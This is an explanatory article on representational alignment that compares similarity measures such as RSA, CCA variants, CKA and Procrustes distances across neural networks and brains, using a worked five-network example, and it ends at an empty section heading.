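# Representational alignment across neural networks: similarity, functional and causal definitions

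## What is representational alignment?

Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, a network and a brain, two people, or a person and a monkey. Neuroscientists measure it to learn which computer models resemble a given brain region, and cognitive scientists measure it to learn whether speakers of different languages organise their concepts alike. Machine learning researchers use it to compare networks that differ in design or training, and sometimes to make one network more like another. These groups have worked mostly separately and used different names for it, such as latent space alignment, conceptual alignment and representational similarity. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common vocabulary for these fields.

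Researchers agree more on the general idea than on how to test for it. Some compare how each system arranges a set of inputs, some test whether one network can use another's representation, and some swap parts of internal states and observe the effect on behaviour. In AI safety, "alignment" instead means that a system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value.

### Representations and activation matrices

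A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. When the network processes a photograph, every unit in a chosen layer produces an activation. These activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, put the same idea in spatial terms for brains. Each neuron in a region is one axis of a space, and the pattern of activity that an object evokes is a point whose coordinates are the activities of the individual neurons. On their account, the layout of the points for many objects defines the representation.

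A single point has no layout, so researchers run many inputs through the network and stack the vectors in a table, the activation matrix. With N inputs and a layer of D units, the table has N rows and D columns. Row i holds the whole layer's response to input i, and column j holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write this compactly. If $f^{(1)}, f^{(2)}, \dots$ are the functions that successive layers compute and $X$ is the table of inputs, then the representation at layer $l$ is

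$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}.$$

Image networks often produce a grid of activations for each input instead of a vector, so one flattens the grid into a single row. A typical comparison starts from two matrices, $R$ and $R'$, with one row per input, computed on the same inputs in the same order.

### The correspondence problem

Subtracting $R'$ from $R$ entry by entry is generally not a useful way to compare them. If the layers have different widths, so that one table has 500 columns and the other has 2,000, the subtraction is undefined. Even when the widths are equal, nothing makes column 12 in one network correspond to column 12 in the other.

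The order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, swaps two columns of the activation matrix but doesn't change the function the network computes. There is also no reason to expect two networks trained from different random weights to represent the same property in the same numbered unit, and they may not represent it in a single unit at all. One network might have a unit that responds to colour, while another spreads colour over several units that also vary with shape. Klabunde and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points that look quite different until one is rotated by 90 degrees. Such a rotation changes every column of the matrix, but the next layer can compensate for it completely, because it takes weighted sums of its inputs and a suitable change to the weights undoes the rotation.

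A comparison should not always ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have fixed meanings by design, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations would destroy their interpretability. Before measuring, researchers have to choose which differences to ignore, based on which ones matter for their question.

The correspondence problem arises in a classifier's hidden layers, where the coordinates have no agreed names, but not at its output. If two image classifiers have the same list of classes, the output for "cat" in one corresponds to the output for "cat" in the other, so we can compare them directly. Using a method that ignores the order of units would make no sense there because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, it would find no difference between two networks that give 100% probability to different classes.

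The problem is worse for brains because different methods record at different scales. A scanner records voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons, while an electrode may record a single cell. A voxel in one person has no natural counterpart among the electrodes in a monkey or the units in a computer model. Researchers can try to estimate a mapping between them, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit warn that this is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

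### Comparing relations instead of units

Do two people who look at the same colour have the same experience? Sucholutsky and colleagues trace this question back to John Locke. The modern way around the correspondence problem comes from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 proposed matching the relations among objects to the relations among their representations, rather than matching each object to its own representation. They called such a match a second-order isomorphism. The internal representation of a square, they observed, need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

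Neuroscience seriously took up the idea with *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which named the method RSA. The paper identifies the "correspondency" problem as the obstacle to relating brain recordings, behaviour and computer models, and proposes comparing patterns of dissimilarity instead of the activity patterns themselves. For each system, one computes how dissimilar the responses to every pair of stimuli are and enters the results in a table with one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the number of neurons, voxels or units. Two systems that have seen the same stimuli therefore yield tables with the same size and labels, which can be correlated without pairing units. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, more than 3,300 later works had cited the 2008 paper.

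Machine learning researchers have since adopted RSA and developed related methods, and the original reason for using it still holds. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses RSA to compare vision networks with human brain scans, recordings from macaques and human similarity judgments because the units of these sources do not correspond. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies Shepard and Chipman's distinction to analogies between distant subject areas. It tests for a second-order match, in which the concepts in one area are related to one another in the same way as the concepts in the other, rather than a first-order match, in which two concepts share a direction in the representation.

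*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) partly explains why relations can agree when units do not. Two networks that begin training from small random weights end up with differently tuned units but nearly identical tables of similarities. If they begin from large random weights, the tables differ too. Comparing relations therefore removes arbitrary differences between units, but the relations themselves may still differ. Whether they agree depends on how the networks learned, so agreement has to be measured.

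### What a study has to specify

Sucholutsky and colleagues define representational alignment as the degree to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. Agreement can mean many things, and their framework breaks it into five choices that researchers make in most studies. They illustrate these choices with an early RSA experiment that compared how monkeys and humans represent objects.

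The *data* are the inputs over which the comparison runs, here pictures of common objects. The *systems* are the monkey and the human. Nobody can observe the full state of either brain, so the researcher takes *measurements*. These are electrode recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of the same region in the human. The researcher then converts the measurements into *embeddings*, a form in which they can be compared. Here the embeddings are the two tables of pairwise dissimilarities. An *alignment function* turns the two embeddings into one number. The monkey study used a correlation between the tables and found that the two species' representations agreed.

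Some of these steps become trivial with artificial networks, because the experimenter can read every activation exactly and often uses the activation matrix without a separate embedding. The choice of data still matters. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture go together, so a network that relies on texture can look well aligned with a person who relies on shape. Only pictures that separate the two will expose the difference. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which the same neurons appeared to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another. The choice of which layer or component of the network to measure can also change the result radically.

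The choice of alignment function affects the result as much as the data does. Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal X and 1% for signal Y, and a second system with the proportions reversed. A regression that predicts each system's activity from the other's would score the two as identical, because both signals are present in both systems. RSA would score them as very dissimilar, because distances between inputs depend almost entirely on X in one system and on Y in the other. Both results are valid, but regression is better for finding out what information is available, and RSA is better for finding out what dominates each system's activity. The framework therefore doesn't endorse a particular function. It requires only that the function return a single number that expresses similarity or dissimilarity. The function need not be symmetric,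 so the alignment of one system to another may differ from the alignment in the opposite direction.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also sort studies by aim. Some only *measure* alignment, as the monkey experiment did, and leave both systems unchanged. Others *bridge* two representations by bringing them into a shared space. Neuroscientists do this with brain scans from different people, whose brains differ in shape, so that they can average the responses or apply a decoder trained on one group to somebody new. Studies of a third kind try to *increase* alignment by changing at least one of the systems. For example, engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the internal representations of a large "teacher", and researchers have adjusted vision models to fit people's judgments of which of three images is the odd one out.

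The choice of function depends on whether the aim is to measure alignment or increase it. A correlation between rank orders is a sensible measure, but it has no usable gradient, the slope that a training procedure follows, so a researcher who wants to increase alignment needs a smoother function. A flexible enough map can transform almost any high-dimensional representation into another, so a good fit after training is poor evidence that two systems were alike to begin with. Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore insist on testing a learned map on data not used to fit it.

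### Three definitions of agreement

A score computed from activations does not measure how the network uses them. Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and treat a system's internal responses as representations only insofar as they play a representation-like role in its behaviour. Comparing two tables of activations cannot establish such a role. Researchers interested in this role have therefore turned to other kinds of test, which rely on other definitions of alignment.

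Two systems are geometrically similar when they arrange the same inputs in similar positions relative to one another, so that inputs close together in one representation are also close together in the other. Researchers compute this similarity from the two activation matrices alone, usually by comparing the pairwise distances or inner products between the inputs' representations.

Functional alignment is the extent to which two representations let a network do the same things on a given task. Researchers usually test it by stitching, which means using a trained map to feed one network's representation into the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs.

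Causal alignment is agreement in how behaviour changes when corresponding parts of internal states are swapped. Experimenters test for it with an interchange intervention. They replace part of a network's state on one input with the corresponding part from another input or another network, then check whether the output matches the prediction.

The literature uses "functional" in two ways. Klabunde and colleagues define functional similarity as agreement between the outputs of two complete networks. Two networks can agree in this sense while working quite differently inside. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead connects the term with stitching, which concerns how a single layer's representation can be used. The paper also found that stitching often works better in one direction than in the other, so one successful stitch does not show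 that two representations are interchangeable.

Two neural networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed this mathematically in *Not all solutions are created equal* for deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums. These are among the simplest multi-layer networks, so the mismatch does not depend on any special feature of large models.

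### Five small networks

An example small enough to check by hand shows where the definitions disagree. Five networks, A to E, receive the same four inputs, which vary in colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape s (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle). The task is to report the colour, and all five networks do so without error. They differ in an intermediate layer of two units.

Network A represents an input's two properties, c and s, with one unit each, as (c, s). Network B's representation is A's rotated anticlockwise by 45 degrees, which gives ((c − s)/√2, (c + s)/√2). Networks C, D and E represent the same input as (3c, s), (c, 0) and (c, c), respectively.

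| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, √2) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (√2, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−√2, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −√2) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The 4×2 matrix under each letter is that network's activation matrix. The later layers of A, C and D output red when the first coordinate is positive and blue when it is negative. B's later layers add the two coordinates, which cancels the shape and leaves √2 times c, and then use the sign of the sum. E's later layers use only the first coordinate, so the second copy of the colour does not affect the output.

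Which of these pairs are aligned? A has a unit that tracks colour, but B has none. B's first unit, for example, outputs 0 for both a red square and a blue circle. Yet when the four inputs are plotted, they form the same square in both networks, rotated by 45 degrees. C represents colour and shape in the same units as A, but places the two colours three times as far apart. D no longer represents shape and is no worse at the task. In E, the second unit's activations match the first's exactly, yet the network still names the right colour if the second unit is overwritten with any number.

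## How do similarity measures compare two networks?

Measures of geometric similarity turn two activation matrices, $R$ and $R'$, into a single number. They differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score as it was. In the definition that Klabunde and colleagues give, a measure $m$ is invariant to a group of transformations if

$$m(R, R') = m(\varphi(R), \varphi'(R'))$$

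for all $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in the group. When one of these transformations turns one representation into another, the measure cannot tell the two apart.

Reordering the units is the mildest transformation. Orthogonal transformations include reorderings, rotations and reflections, and they preserve every distance and angle between inputs. Invertible linear maps include all of these and may also stretch or shear the representation, which changes the distances but loses no information. Uniform rescaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number, is one of the simplest invertible linear maps. Translation, which adds a constant to each unit, is not a linear map. Most measures remove its effect by first centring the matrix, which means subtracting each unit's mean.

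Of the five example networks, B is a rotation of A. C is an invertible linear map of A but not a rotation, because it stretches only colour. No linear map can recover A from D, because D does not encode shape. E is D rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged by √2. Every unit has mean zero, so the formulas below apply without centring.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates the two networks' tables of distances, using each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of inputs once:

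$$\mathrm{RSA}(R, R') = \rho_s\big(v(S), v(S')\big)$$

Here $S$ is the table of distances, $v$ turns it into a list, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders instead of values. The example has four inputs, which form six pairs of three kinds.

| Pairs that differ in | Distance in A | Distance in C | Distance in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (two pairs) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
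| Colour only (two pairs) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Both (two pairs) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 2 |

Ranking the six distances from smallest to largest, with tied pairs given their average rank, gives the three kinds ranks of 2.5, 2.5 and 5.5 in A; 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 in C; and 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5 in D. The ranks correlate at 0.87 for A and C and 0.50 for A and D. A and B score 1 because their distances are the same, and D and E score 1 because E's distances are all √2 times D's.

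In RSA, the researcher chooses a distance measure and a correlation measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that Spearman's correlation is the usual choice because it does not assume that the two systems' distances are linearly related. That is sensible when comparing a brain scan with a computer model, but Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the distances, so it discards information about how far apart the colours are in C. A and C score 0.87 with Spearman's correlation but 0.56 with Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves.

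The choice of distance determines which transformations leave the comparison unchanged. Euclidean distances do not change under rotation or translation, and ranking the distances removes the effect of uniform rescaling. The method's inventors instead used a distance based on the correlation between two inputs' activity patterns across units. Rotating the axes can change this correlation. It is also undefined when all units respond equally to an input, as in A's response of (1, 1) to a red square.

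### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older statistical method that ignores far more. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With centred matrices, the $i$-th canonical correlation is

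$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, w_i'} \frac{\langle R w_i,\, R' w_i' \rangle}{\|R w_i\|\,\|R' w_i'\|}, \qquad R w_i \perp R w_j,\; R' w_i' \perp R' w_j' \text{ for } j < i.$$

Canonical correlations can be calculated directly, without a trial-and-error search, as Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) show in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The first step is to whiten each layer, which means transforming it so that its units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of the matrix of covariances between the two whitened layers. The similarity score is usually their mean or the mean of their squares.

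Whitening removes every stretch and shear, so CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps as well as to translation. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights can be changed to undo any invertible linear map, not just a rotation. On this view, A and C have the same representation, and CCA gives them a score of 1.

Comparing A with D shows a weakness. D's second unit is always 0, so it cannot be whitened and has to be dropped. The one remaining canonical correlation, for colour, equals 1. The average over the remaining dimensions is therefore also 1, although D represents only half of what A does.

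Real layers vary only slightly along many directions, and CCA gives these directions as much weight as the rest. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, argued that they are mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA, keeps just enough of each layer's principal directions to account for 99% of its variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. In support of their argument, they showed that restricting a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to the 25 most important directions found by SVCCA left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. The cut-off weakens the invariance, because stretching can change which directions SVCCA keeps. In C, colour accounts for 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both colour and shape. If C had stretched colour tenfold, colour would account for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, and SVCCA would discard shape.

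Morcos and colleagues preferred weights to a cut-off. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early in training stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones continued to drift. A plain mean counts this drift as disagreement and so tends to underestimate similarity. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), is

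$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(R, R') = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ is the response of that layer's unit $j$ to all the inputs. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets more weight.

For example, take C and a hypothetical layer (c, cs), whose second unit outputs +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two pictures. The layers share only colour, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and their mean is 0.5. PWCCA is asymmetric, since it gives 0.75 when C supplies the weights, because colour then counts three times as much as shape, and 0.5 when the other layer supplies them. The score can also change under rotation, because PWCCA adds up absolute values unit by unit. The order of the units cannot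 matter, because the sum runs over all of them, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to it.

### The case against ignoring every linear map

The CCA methods were the standard tools in machine learning when Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that they ignore too many differences between representations. Their first argument is a theorem about layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs and whose responses to those inputs are linearly independent. A linear map can turn the responses of one such layer into those of any other, so a measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps must give all such layers the same score when comparing them with any given layer. With 1,000 images and layers of 4,096 units, the score would usually carry no information. Collecting more inputs was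 not always practical, because some convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, had layers with more units than their training sets had images.

Their second argument is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, does not treat all linear maps alike, even if a later layer could compensate for any of them. In linear models, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns and how soon. Rotations don't have this effect in linear models or in networks whose starting weights favour no direction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly notes that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit during training, applies an invertible linear map and changes the network's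 behaviour. The paper questions whether a measure should ignore such a change.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the relative variance along different directions is informative. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, and engineers successfully use distances between internal representations to judge whether two images look alike. CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their highest-variance directions or only in their lowest-variance ones.

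They concluded that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling but no other linear map. A measure that also ignored separate rescalings of each unit would have the original problem again, because it would ignore every invertible linear map. Any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by separate rescalings of the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection.

These arguments address a different question from the earlier view that a later layer can undo a linear map, so they do not refute it. Researchers have reason to ignore stretching if they want to know what information a suitably adjusted later layer could extract, but not if they want to know what a network has come to emphasise in training.

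### Centered kernel alignment

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommended is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network it uses the table of inner products between inputs, $K = RR^\top$. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is large when they are long and point the same way. Linear CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

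$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K K')}{\|K\|_F\, \|K'\|_F} = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\, \|R'^\top R'\|_F}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(KK')$ sums the entry-by-entry products of the tables, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two forms are equal because comparing inputs pair by pair and comparing units pair by pair give the same total. The score runs from 0 to 1. Statisticians had long known linear CKA as the RV coefficient, and psychologists as Tucker's congruence coefficient, which dates from 1951. Other kernels, or ways of scoring the similarity of two inputs, can replace the inner product. Most researchers use the linear version, and Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with the most common alternative.

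In each row of A's table, a picture's inner product is 2 with itself, 0 with each picture that shares one of its properties, and −2 with the picture that shares neither. In C, the values are 10 with itself, 8 with the picture of the same colour, −8 with the picture of the same shape, and −10 with the picture that shares neither. Multiplying the matching values in A and C and adding the products gives 40 per row, or 160 over the four rows. The sizes of the two tables are √32 and √1312, so the CKA of A and C is 160/√(32 × 1312), or 0.78. D's values, in the same order as C's, are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the same calculation gives 0.71 for A and D. A and B score 1 because their tables are identical. D and E also score 1 because every entry in E's table is twice the matching entry in D's.

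C and D score 0.99. CKA therefore rates C as much closer to a network that has lost shape than to A, which has kept it. Kornblith and colleagues' own analysis explains the result:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j' \langle u_i, u_j' \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ are the principal directions of the first layer and $\lambda_i$ are the sums of squares along them, which are proportional to the variances. Without the $\lambda$ terms, and apart from normalisation, this is the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is a form of CCA that weights each direction by its variance. Colour has nine times the variance of shape in C, so losing shape barely lowers CKA.

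To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was in the same position. The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar. Linear CKA matched them 99.3% of the time, while the CCA measures, including SVCCA and PWCCA, matched them between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. With Transformers, the design behind today's language models, every measure did reasonably well, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best.

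### Procrustes and shape distances

CKA and RSA compare tables. Procrustes analysis compares the clouds of points themselves, after turning one to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(R, R') = \min_{Q} \|R - R'Q\|_F = \sqrt{\|R\|_F^2 + \|R'\|_F^2 - 2\|R^\top R'\|_*}$$

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections $Q$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one layer has fewer units than the other, we can add columns of zeros to its matrix. The result is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match.

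A and B are at distance 0. A and C are at distance 4, because the best fit leaves each colour coordinate off by 2 in all four pictures. A and D are at distance 2. Procrustes thus places A nearer to D than to C, whereas CKA and RSA do the opposite. The reversal comes from size. C's cloud is much larger than A's, and plain Procrustes counts that as a difference. Dividing each matrix by its overall size and measuring an angle instead removes the effect:

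$$\theta(R, R') = \min_{Q} \arccos \frac{\langle R, R'Q \rangle}{\|R\|_F\, \|R'\|_F}$$

This angular distance is 26.6 degrees for A and C, 45 degrees for A and D, and 0 for D and E.

Both distances belong to a family described by Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. The researcher chooses which transformations $Q$ may be, as long as they form a group and preserve distances. If $Q$ may only reorder units, A and B are no longer identical but 45 degrees apart, because no reordering turns B's mixed units into A's separate ones. If the researcher whitens both layers first, the angular distance becomes a version of CCA, and a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 moves gradually from one extreme to the other:

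$$\phi_\alpha(R) = R\big(\alpha I + (1 - \alpha)(R^\top R)^{-1/2}\big)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 0$ fully whitens it. This turns the disagreement over linear maps into an adjustable setting. However, in tests on convolutional networks, measures that allowed more transformations needed more inputs before their scores stabilized.

Williams and colleagues argued mainly that a dissimilarity should be a true metric. A metric is zero only for representations that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from one network to another is never more than the distance by way of a third. Regression is not symmetric, since a linear fit predicts D from A perfectly but predicts only half of A's variance from D. RSA, CKA and the mean canonical correlation are symmetric, but subtracting these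 scores from 1 gives dissimilarities that can violate the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality fails in the example. With CKA, the dissimilarity is 0.22 between A and C, 0.01 between C and D, and 0.29 between A and D. With RSA, the figures are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50. In both cases, the dissimilarity between A and D is larger than the other two combined. Taking the arccosine of the similarity score fixes this. The CKA scores become angles of 38.7, 6.3 and 45 degrees, and the Procrustes angles are 26.6, 18.4 and 45 degrees. For both measures, the angle between A and D exactly equals the sum of the other two.

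Williams and colleagues also found such violations in real data, from 48 regions of the mouse brain and a large public collection of image networks. Subtracting a Procrustes-type similarity from 1 produced violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of networks compared at their first layer. A standard form of RSA produced them for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. The violations matter when sorting thousands of networks into groups, rather than comparing just two, because clustering methods assume that two things close to a third are close to each other. Switching to the proper metric changed the groupings of brain regions noticeably, though not drastically.

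### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The measures so far use every distance or inner product, and the largest often have the most influence. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only local relations. For each input $i$ one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation, the sets $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}'_k(i)$, and computes the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(R, R') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}'_k(i)|}{k}$$

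Some researchers divide by the size of the two sets' union instead. This Jaccard version gives lower scores, so an input that keeps half its neighbours scores 1/3 rather than 1/2. The invariances again depend on the distance. With Euclidean distance, rotation, translation and uniform rescaling leave the score unchanged, as does any other distortion that preserves each input's nearest neighbours, however much it alters the overall layout. This makes the measure useful for studying which inputs a network represents as most similar.

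For k = 2, a picture's nearest neighbours in A are the one with the same colour and the one with the same shape. The nearest neighbours are the same in C, although the second is now three times as far away as the first, so A and C score 1. A and D have no definite score because of ties. Four inputs are too few for this measure because even unrelated representations would share two thirds of their neighbours on average, according to the formula k/(N − 1) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

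### The measures side by side

The table lists each measure's invariances. All the measures are invariant to the order of the units and, if the matrices are centred first, to translation.

| Measure | Ignores rotation and reflection | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores every invertible linear map | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
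| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut | No |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Angular shape distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The scores for the example networks follow from these properties. For CCA, D and E count as one-dimensional.

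| Pair | RSA | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| A and C | 0.87 | 1 | 0.78 | 4 | 26.6° |
| A and D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 45° |
| C and D | 0.87 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.47 | 18.4° |
| D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0° |

The perfect scores for A and B show that the two networks arrange the pictures identically, but they do not show that only A has a unit for colour. The lower CKA and RSA scores for A and C reflect a change of emphasis, but could be mistaken for a sign of missing information. D is missing information, yet its CKA score with A is only slightly lower than C's, so a score of 0.7 or 0.8 does not show whether information is missing or only the emphasis has changed. D and E agree on everything except size, but the scores do not show that E's second unit is a copy that the network never uses.

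### Similarity as agreement between readouts

None of these formulas mentions what a representation is for. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, nevertheless proved that several of them measure how far two representations agree when put to use. Their proof imagines attaching one new output unit to each layer. This readout takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations and tries to reproduce a target $z$, which has one number per input. The best weights $w$ maximise

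$$\frac{1}{N} z^\top R w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top G(R)\, w.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the choice of $G$. The solution is $w^* = \frac{1}{N} G(R)^{-1} R^\top z$. Doing the same for the other layer gives weights $v^*$, and the inner product of the two readouts' outputs measures how well they agree on that target. The final step is to average over targets. If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average is

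$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle R w^*, R' v^* \rangle = \mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K} \tilde{K}'), \qquad \tilde{K} = \frac{1}{N} R\, G(R)^{-1} R^\top.$$

If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which penalises the size of the weights, normalising the result gives exactly linear CKA. Setting $G$ to the layer's covariance matrix instead, which penalises the size of the output, gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Mixing the two penalties gives GULP, a distance designed to compare the predictions of regression models.

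This turns the argument over linear maps into one about what to penalize. When large weights are penalized, a readout makes little use of low-variance directions. C's readout reproduces colour nine times as strongly as shape, while A's reproduces both equally, and their average agreement is 0.78. When only the size of the output is penalized, C's readout can amplify shape without any extra penalty, and the two readouts are identical for every target. For A and D, the readouts agree if the target is colour, but if the target is shape, D's readout can only output 0. Their average agreement over all targets is 0.71.

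Under this interpretation, CKA also does not measure agreement on any particular task. When the target is colour, the only task the five networks perform, every pair has a normalised agreement of 1. The CKA between A and D is below 1 only because of targets that neither network was trained on. The interpretation also assumes uncorrelated targets, which assign values to inputs regardless of their similarity, while most real tasks give similar inputs similar answers. Harvey and colleagues say that this assumption can be relaxed, and suggest comparing networks on a chosen target, or on the targets where the networks agree most and least.

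Procrustes distance has a looser connection to readouts. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between the two layers after the normalisation that $G$ implies, with each table $\tilde{K}$ scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. Harvey and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{P^4}{\mathcal{R}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|R w^* - R' v^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{\mathcal{R}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of dimensions over which the two tables differ. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts agree closely on average. The reverse holds only if $\mathcal{R}$ is small. When many small differences are spread over many dimensions, the Procrustes distance can be large while the average readouts hardly differ.

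### What the measures need and what they leave out

The best argument for these measures is that they need only two systems' responses to the same inputs. They don't require labels, a task, a trained map or access to later layers. This makes them usable on brains, where nobody can feed one region's activity into another person's cortex to test whether it still works. For instance, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses RSA to compare electrical recordings from the scalp, fMRI scans and the layers of an image network, based on the distances among 24 object conditions.

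Similarity scores can reveal something about a network's performance even though they are computed without labels. Kornblith and colleagues built image networks with each layer repeated two, four or eight times. More than half of the layers in the deepest network were very similar to the last layer, as measured by CKA. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were contributing almost nothing. The measures also require little enough computation for large surveys. Williams and colleagues mapped 48 mouse brain regions using only shape distances and found that anatomically related regions lay close together.

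Because these measures ignore rotation, their scores reveal little about how individual units divide up the work. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. CKA relative to the normal networks was 0.976 for both groups, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score differed significantly between them. However, a measure of how the units were grouped fell from 0.96 in the normal networks to 0.50 in the specialised ones. The specialised networks also performed somewhat worse on blurred images, so the two groups differed in behaviour as well as internal organisation.

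The choice of measure also cannot make up for a poor choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this on speech models, using acoustics as an independent account of how vowels should be arranged. They compared 27 representations across 15 languages with that arrangement. Pre-trained models matched it better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on average. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Changing the number of categories had almost no effect. Comparisons of the five example networks also depend on the inputs. If every picture showed a square, A's second unit would be constant, centring would remove it, and no measure in the table could distinguish A from D.

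## What counts as a high similarity score?

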